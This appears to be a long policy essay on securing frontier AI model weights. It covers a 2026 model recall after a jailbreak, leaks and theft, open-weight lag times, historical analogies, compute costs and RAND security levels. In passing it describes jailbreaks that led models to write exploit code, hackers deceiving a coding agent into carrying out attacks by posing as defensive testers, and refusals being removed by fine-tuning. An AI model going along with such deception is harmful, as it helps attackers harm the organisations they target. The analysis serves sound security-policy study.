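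The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It also reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

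Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department revoked the directive on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back from 1 July, after about 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

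The withdrawal worked because the weights had not left controlled servers. Anthropic does not say this, but it follows from how people used the models. Users sent requests to services run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so they had no copy of the weights to keep when the service stopped. Anthropic could also repair the safeguards for every user at once, because every request passed through servers where it could add the new classifier.

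Even so, Anthropic could not take back the answers users had saved during the three days Fable 5 was available, including any code or lists of vulnerabilities. The withdrawal also cut off Americans, although the order was aimed at foreigners.

Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, was made by Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Even if the US government had been equally worried about that model, no company could have switched it off for everyone.

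Open weights cannot be recalled, which is an advantage for a country that depends on foreign hosted models for its cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that a country in this position can lose access to the models it depends on in days, and they suggest open-weight models as one hedge.

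### Open release, public leaks and secret theft

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the power that Anthropic used in June. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that the developer cannot rescind access or moderate how people use the model. Mistral itself published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that also spread LLaMA. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

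Governments have somewhat more influence over very large models. NTIA expects these to run more often in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its file takes up 2.8 terabytes, so very few people could run it at home. A government could order cloud companies in its own country not to run such a model, which would stop many users but not those who own enough chips or rent them abroad.

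It would also work only for a while. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The original file may still need a data centre, but by then people can get much the same capability from a smaller model.

A public leak has much the same result as an open release, except that the developer does not choose when it happens. Before an open release, the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and decide not to publish if it finds them. A leak can happen before the developer has finished testing.

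Secret theft by a state is different, because the number of holders may rise only from one to two. The thief has good reasons not to share the file, since doing so would risk exposing the theft and would give others a capability they might use against the thief. A government that mainly wants to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists has therefore not yet failed. But it now depends on the thief's computer security as well as the developer's, since someone else could steal or leak the second copy.

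### Permanent possession and temporary advantage

Whoever has a copy of the weights can keep it indefinitely, and the model will work as well in ten years as it does today. The holder's advantage over other people lasts only until they have an equally good model. One way to estimate how long that takes is to look at the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and open-weight ones.

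Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, on an index meant for comparing models over time, to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model as of 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Several other leading open-weight models were between two and six months behind when they appeared.

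Other measurements of general ability show a similar gap. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026.

The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested two older open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the figures do not show that the gap widened again.

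These numbers give a rough idea of what a leak would have changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the beginning of September. If Fable 5.1's weights had leaked on the day of its release, the public would have had a better model for about nine weeks than any it could legally download. After that, anyone could have downloaded an equally good model from Moonshot, at least by this score. Moonshot's release would not have undone anything people had already done with the leaked model or removed their copies, but those copies would no longer have been better than what everyone else could download.

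Models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of Kimi K3 that AISI and its American counterpart published in July 2026. In one test, models had to build attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, while the best closed models averaged 20 out of 41. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison overstates what ordinary customers could do with those models. It is a fairly good guide to what a thief could do, since a thief with the weights could remove safeguards too.

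A stolen model might keep its advantage for longer than the averages suggest, for two reasons. First, Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, someone who steals it at the start gains those extra months. Second, the gap depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says that Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with American ones within months, partly by distilling the American models. If American companies prevented distillation, or Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, a leaked model could stay ahead for longer.

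### EternalBlue

A stolen file can do a lot of damage even when defenders already have a fix for it, as a leak in 2017 showed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run programs on another computer without a password. According to press reports, the agency had used it secretly for more than five years.

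Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly because the NSA had learned of the theft and warned the company. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and destroyed their data. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

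The patch was therefore available a month before the leak, 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. EternalBlue could not break into a computer that had the patch, but many owners had not installed it. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to patched ones, so a single unpatched computer could endanger a whole network. Nobody ever recalled EternalBlue, but it became much less useful as people updated their systems.

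EternalBlue also shows that a state can fail to keep a secret even when it has strong reasons to. The NSA kept the exploit to itself for years before it became public. If a government stole a frontier model, its copy might leak in the same way.

A leaked AI model would be harder to neutralise than EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw and could be stopped with one patch. A model that is good at hacking can look for other flaws. Defenders can use a similar model to find the same flaws first, but their fixes can also help an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a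 web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. Microsoft's customers had a month to install the patch before EternalBlue became public, but Firefox users could not yet have installed these fixes.

### The adaptation buffer

If a capability is going to spread, a government can use the time before it does to prepare. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

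Toner argues that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Controls can therefore work quite well at the frontier, where only a few organisations can afford the computers. They work badly against a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid, because more and more people can afford to reach it.

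Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Toner still favors delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a while and trying to forecast them earlier, because both give defenders longer to prepare.

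Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. They see it as a complement to controls on models, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that could find software flaws and build attacks on them by itself. The company gave it to around 50 organisations so that they could repair important software first. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, treat the two models' abilities as comparable in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards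 between 64% and 100% of the time. They report that defenders had by then used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

People disagree about how useful this head start was. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that open-weight models were catching up so fast that restricting one closed model no longer mattered. That argument is persuasive if the aim is to keep the ability from spreading at all. But a four-month delay is useful if defenders repair thousands of flaws in that time, though less so if they only find them. Just Security warns that organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch, and that many schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford good defences or still run old systems for which no patch exists.

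By October, a rush of critical vulnerabilities had put the people who respond to such emergencies under strain, according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time.

A leak or theft takes away some or all of this time. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers could have started on the same day as the defenders. If a state had secretly stolen them, it would have had the model while everyone else planned as though they still had months to prepare. So securing the weights has some value even if similar models will soon be everywhere.

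Adaptation may also fail without any theft. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too difficult, and that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner is much less confident that adaptation can deal with AI systems that escape human control.

Biological weapons are probably the hardest case. In computing, the tool that finds a flaw can also help to repair it, and a company can send the repair to millions of machines in a day. According to Just Security, the Mythos approach is uniquely suited to cyber risks, largely for this reason. No one can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. By Raschka's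 measure, open-weight models have usually caught up in less than half of those eleven months.

Some biological defences can be prepared before anyone knows which disease they will be needed for. Toner mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses, and checks on people who order synthetic DNA. Toner thought the time to prepare had already begun, because AI companies' own tests suggested that their models would soon be able to help novices make known pathogens. But these defences take years to build, and a leak could give people such a model before the defences were ready.

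## What a thief gains and what the thief still lacks

A stolen model has to be run before it is any use. The third premise of the argument from copying, that having the file gives the holder the model's capability, leaves out this step. The premise is nearly true for a government with a large data centre but much less true for a person with a laptop, mostly because the person lacks the chips.

### What comes with the file

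Everything the model learned in training is in the weights, so a thief gets all of its abilities at once without paying for the training. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who works at the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These estimates leave out much of the spending on staff and infrastructure, which the thief also avoids.

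The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the hackers convinced the model that it was doing defensive security testing, then left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could detect the attacks because the requests went through its own service. If the group had run a stolen copy on its own machines, Anthropic would not have seen the requests. The hackers also would not have needed to deceive the model, because they could have removed its refusals by fine-tuning it.

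### What the thief has to find elsewhere

The weights do not include the program that runs them. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) shows how much work that program can take when a model has a new design. The developers of vLLM, free software for running open-weight models, had to adapt it to Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size running summary of the text, whereas an ordinary model keeps a record that grows with every word, so the developers had to redesign how vLLM stores and reuses this memory. They also had to write code that puts each request in the exact format K3 requires, with special markers separating the user's words from instructions and from the results of other software. They had started before the weights came out, and Moonshot had published some of its own code to help.

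Someone who stole a closed model would get no such help. Nevo accepts that a thief can't always work out a model's exact architecture from the weights, and needs some understanding of machine learning to run it, but considers these small obstacles compared with training a model from scratch. That seems right for a skilled intruder, because the servers that run the model also hold its software. The software is a tiny fraction of the size of the weights, so a thief who can take the weights can probably take the software too. An employee who hurriedly copies only the weights onto a drive might have more trouble running the model.

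A thief might also lack the software that companies sell with their models to let them use a computer and carry out long tasks, but a public alternative can work nearly as well. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's model scored 67.5 on a coding test called DeepSWE with the company's own agent software and 67.3 with a public alternative.

The thief also doesn't get later versions of the model. Moonshot published a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months after K3. Spheron, a company that rents out computing, gives the same file size for both, so the improvement presumably came from better training. If Moonshot had kept both models secret and someone had stolen the first, the thief could not have turned it into the second by adding chips. Nevo thinks missing later versions is important if the concern is competition between countries, though even then a theft might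 put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It hardly matters if the concern is that the stolen model can help with a terrible crime.

### Running a model of 2.8 trillion parameters

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that rate, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. To run a model quickly, its user has to keep the weights in the memory of the AI chips themselves. Nvidia's H200, a widely used chip, has 141 gigabytes:

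1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip ≈ 9.9 chips

The thief would need twelve H200s to hold the weights. Ten would just hold them at the estimated size, but the actual file is 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than eleven can hold. The file is larger than estimated partly because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains.

The chips also need memory for the text the model is reading and writing, which can take up a lot of space when the model works through a long document or a big software project. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3*, a guide for companies that want to run the model, uses 32 H200s for a single copy. Newer chips have more memory. vLLM's developers found that K3 "can barely fit" in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips.

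A patient thief could probably manage with fewer. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so the thief could keep most of the file in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, and accept slow answers.

Running 10,000 separate copies at the same time, at ten chips each, would take 100,000 H200s. But one set of weights in memory can serve many sessions, which are jobs the model works on independently of each other. The table scales up Nvidia's tests, in which a typical request had 64,000 tokens of input and each session produced about 40 to 58 tokens a second. The last two columns assume that larger installations are as efficient as the ones Nvidia tested.

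| Chip and serving software | Chips in the test | Sessions at once | Chips for 1,000 sessions | Chips for 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, vLLM | 32 | 4 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| GB300, vLLM | 16 | 24 | about 670 | about 6,700 |
| GB300, SGLang | 16 | 36 | about 450 | about 4,400 |

The H200 row probably overstates what the older chips need. Nvidia's setup for them leaves out a technique in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them all at once. vLLM's developers found that the technique made a single session about three times as fast on newer chips. A thief who accepted slower answers could also fit more sessions onto any of these chips. The choice of chip still makes a very large difference.

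SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* measured speed and cost per token in August 2026. Its figures for the GB300 imply a cost of about $2.30 per chip per hour. At that rate, 16 chips cost $37 an hour, and enough chips for ten thousand sessions cost between $90 million and $135 million a year. The hourly figure appears to be the cost of owning the chips, so anyone renting them would probably pay more.

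The computing needed to run a stolen model still costs little for a few users. In 2024 Nevo called the cost negligible, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But running ten thousand sessions for a year would cost about as much as the computing that trained GPT-4, by the estimate Nevo gave in the same interview.

### Who could use a stolen model

A criminal gang, a medium-sized company or a poor government could run a model the size of K3 for a few dozen sessions on one or two servers with the newest chips, owned or rented. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, lets customers upload their own weights, choose the chips and pay by the hour. Renting is risky for a thief because the stolen weights would be on the machines of a company that keeps billing records and must obey court orders. But the company might not recognise the weights of a model that nobody outside the developer has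 seen.

A thief can do a lot of harm with a few dozen sessions. In Nvidia's slower GB300 test, 16 chips produced about 1,000 tokens a second, or 86 million a day. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, which someone who can afford a server could easily pay. For this kind of misuse, it is nearly true that whoever has the file has the capability.

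It is much less true for a thief who wants to automate a large part of its research or offer the model to a whole country. That thief needs at least thousands of chips, plus the electricity and engineers to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They think that many other countries could run advanced models on their own territory, but that very few could train them at the leaders' pace. A rich country with one large AI data centre might therefore run ten thousand sessions of a model it could not have trained. China could run many more, depending partly on how well export controls limit its supply of chips. A terrorist group could not do anything similar without renting so much computing power that someone would surely notice.

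These estimates are based on one open-weight model, because companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models. A larger model, or one that runs longer on each task, would need more chips.

### The know-how outside the file

The most obvious thing a thief still lacks after taking the weights is the ability to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the algorithmic insights this requires. Some concern the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after that run or make the finished model cheaper to operate.

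A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers can't work without sharing what they know. A training recipe may exist in code on several laptops, an internal document, chat messages and the memories of the people who wrote it. An intruder can steal the code, and a rival can hire one of the researchers or get them talking at a conference. The RAND team consulted twenty experts, who repeatedly named leaks through people as the most serious threat.

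Some insights are easy to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Other insights are harder to steal because they take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement.

The team says that a thief with the weights has "immediate, deployable capability". Stolen insights don't provide a working model, but the thief can apply them to every new model. One of the team's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A thief who stole this method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

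Stealing knowledge of better methods could save a thief a lot of compute. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so a developer two years behind on methods would need about eight times as much compute for the same result. A thief who learned everything developed in those two years could in principle avoid needing the extra compute. The real gain would be smaller, because much of this knowledge becomes public anyway.

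A developer's methods are worth little to a thief who can't train models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training capable models with limited computing power, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A gang with one server would get much more out of stolen weights than stolen methods. For a state that has plenty of chips and engineers but lags in research, the methods could be worth more than any single model. A state that stole both could use the model immediately while it trained a successor. The weights may also reveal some of the methods, since they show parts of the model's design.

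### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

In the most famous theft of nuclear secrets, Klaus Fuchs stole insights. Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, joined the British atomic project in 1941 and the Manhattan Project in the United States in 1943. In 1950, a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for passing secrets to the Soviet Union, according to *What’s the Context?* (2020) on the British government's history blog.

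In Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet programme, says Fuchs handed over the principle of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. Fuchs also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions.

The Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium for its bomb, which required uranium and reactors. Its scientists had been short of uranium and heavy water (a liquid used in some reactors) during the war, The New York Review of Books notes. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the government did not know where it would get enough uranium when Stalin turned the bomb into a crash programme in August 1945. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in one way or another, about half of them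 looking for uranium or mining it. The first test took place in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began.

Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies saved it two or three years. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. On Holloway's dates, espionage shortened the work after Hiroshima by between a third and just over 40%. Nobody can know this precisely, since it depends on guessing how Soviet physicists would have managed alone. For comparison, Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, reportedly said that this find saved them a year in building their first reactor, which may be a third to a half of the time saved by all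 the spying.

The Soviets also had to believe and understand what they stole. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected it was disinformation. Later, Kurchatov had to use the intelligence without revealing its source, so he suggested promising lines of research and had Soviet physicists work through them independently. They could do that because they were already very good, and a country without such physicists would have gained much less.

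### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment in the 1960s tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design gave. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Officials worried about which country would get the bomb next, and called this unknown country the "Nth country". A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, the physicists had a final design for a plutonium implosion bomb after about three years.

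To keep its own knowledge out of the work, the laboratory let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with a facial expression. Dobson recalled decades later that, at the end, James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the one at Hiroshima.

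Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the experiment shows as much as people think. Censors removed nearly all the technical assessment from Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), he points out. In the passages that remain, the laboratory's reviewers disagree with some of the physicists' numbers and consider their confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it had worked at all. The State Department, which invited officials to a briefing on the experiment in 1967, described the design as workable, but the public record does not settle whether it was.

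The physicists did not build a bomb, so they did not face what the report calls the major expense of the weapon, producing plutonium. The laboratory estimated that fifty kilograms would take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, in the dollars of the time.

Frank also thought people exaggerated what a thief could learn from documents. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on. Scholars use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn only by doing the work. In weapons work, this includes knowing how to shape an explosion so that it squeezes the plutonium evenly.

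### Between a blueprint and a warhead

Model weights fall between a blueprint and a warhead, and for most thieves they are closer to a warhead. Fuchs's sketch showed Soviet scientists what to build, but they still had to build it, whereas a thief with the weights already has the model. In a sense, the file already contains the tacit skill that Frank thought so hard to pass on. The thief can use the model's abilities without understanding how the numbers produce them, which even the developer doesn't fully understand. A thief can also check that the file is genuine by running it, while Beria had no quick way to test a physics report.

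Stolen weights are useless without chips, just as a bomb design is useless without plutonium, but chips are much easier to get. Manufacturers make AI chips in huge numbers for ordinary customers, and a thief can rent them by the hour. The Soviet Union needed four years and an enormous workforce to get from the design to a test, whereas a thief who already has suitable chips and the right software might have the model running in days.

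The objection is stronger if the thief wants to use the model on a large scale. A state that needs 80,000 chips and has 2,000 is somewhat like the Soviet Union in 1945, which had a good bomb design but not enough fissile material. Unlike the Soviet Union, which could not use part of a bomb, the state can start using the model immediately with the chips it has.

How much a thief can do with a stolen model depends on the thief's computers, whereas a warhead has its full explosive power no matter who steals it. By the estimates above, a government with 16 GB300 chips to spare could run a stolen model the size of K3 on two or three dozen jobs at once. With 5,000 chips, it could run the same model on roughly ten thousand.

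## How well AI companies can protect their weights

Someone with suitable chips can get most of a model's value from its weights file alone, so it matters a great deal how hard that file is to steal. People who work on this question mostly use terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which divides attackers into five classes and describes a level of protection to match each. The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies.

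### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The team listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights and sorted them into nine categories. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

| Category | Routes | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the maker does not know about |
| Abusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
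| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor that someone built into a security product |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from the equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the building |
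| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the company builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

RAND counts only the first four categories, with 15 routes, as ordinary digital cybersecurity. A company could fix every flaw in its software and still unknowingly hire a spy. Some of the tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

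The experts then estimated how likely it was that each class of attacker would succeed by each route against an average technology company. They gave eight routes the lowest possible score for criminals and amateurs but a higher one for states. They largely agreed about what less capable attackers could do but disagreed much more about states, whose best methods are secret. They broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

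### The five security levels

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, regular updates, a second login step, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, well-protected encryption keys, outside security tests |
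| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, constant monitoring |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, audited equipment |
| SL5 | Operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority | All of SL4, strengthened further, probably with government help |

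A company can reach SL1 largely by buying good products and setting them up properly. SL2 mostly requires doing the same things everywhere. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps because the attacker works there. It therefore needs at least two independent layers of defence and must let fewer people and programs access the weights.

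SL4 depends much more on hardware, because a state's hackers may control any software the company relies on. RAND's example of an SL4 attacker is a state-sponsored group or intelligence agency that can run more than 100 operations at that level a year. Even the most advanced states rarely run the top-priority operations that define SL5, but a team may spend a long time developing methods for a single target.

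In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It urged companies to start investing immediately, and to invest much more than they were on course to. The SL5 Task Force has since begun to work out what an SL5 system would look like in practice.

RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. So when a company says its security is close to SL3, it is usually giving its own opinion.

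### What companies have promised, and who checks

AI companies make most of their security commitments in safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023. RAND noted that such frameworks often named the attackers a company should keep out but did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so.

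Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels. The February 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with a major cyberattack. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Google says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

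Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 security standard because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. The standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing the weights, which puts it near RAND's SL3. It is not designed to stop states that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and gave SL5 as an example of a standard that a company could not meet by itself.

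OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical, and does not use RAND's scale. A model needs strong security once it reaches High. OpenAI had not decided what security would be enough for a Critical model, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it decided.

AI companies have mostly promised to protect the weights of models with today's dangerous abilities against criminals. They have promised protection against states only for models with later abilities, if at all. Each company also largely judges for itself which capability threshold a model has reached and whether its security is good enough.

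For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies' security ranked seventh in importance. Specifications for the best kind of red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second in value for money. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. Still, the ranking suggests that outside experts don't yet have an agreed way to check a company's security claims.

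A recent agreement with the US government will bring in outside auditors, but probably not for this purpose. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

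- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists much the same practices and notes that the companies had already adopted several of them. As both sources describe it, the accord covers what a model might do, such as hacking into other systems, but not the theft of its weights.

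The companies later agreed that each should have an internal team, an external auditor and a published roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the accord morally binding. A company could include weight security in its roadmap and ask the auditor to examine it, but the accord does not appear to require either.

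### The record of known thefts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, but they did not count leaks like those of LLaMA and Miqu. RAND, which was concerned with any loss of control, counted LLaMA and arguably Miqu as irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

The closest case to a confirmed theft since then was an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders used stolen internal credentials to get into customer accounts, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation later found the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number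 of accounts. (Secrets here are passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems.) *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights.

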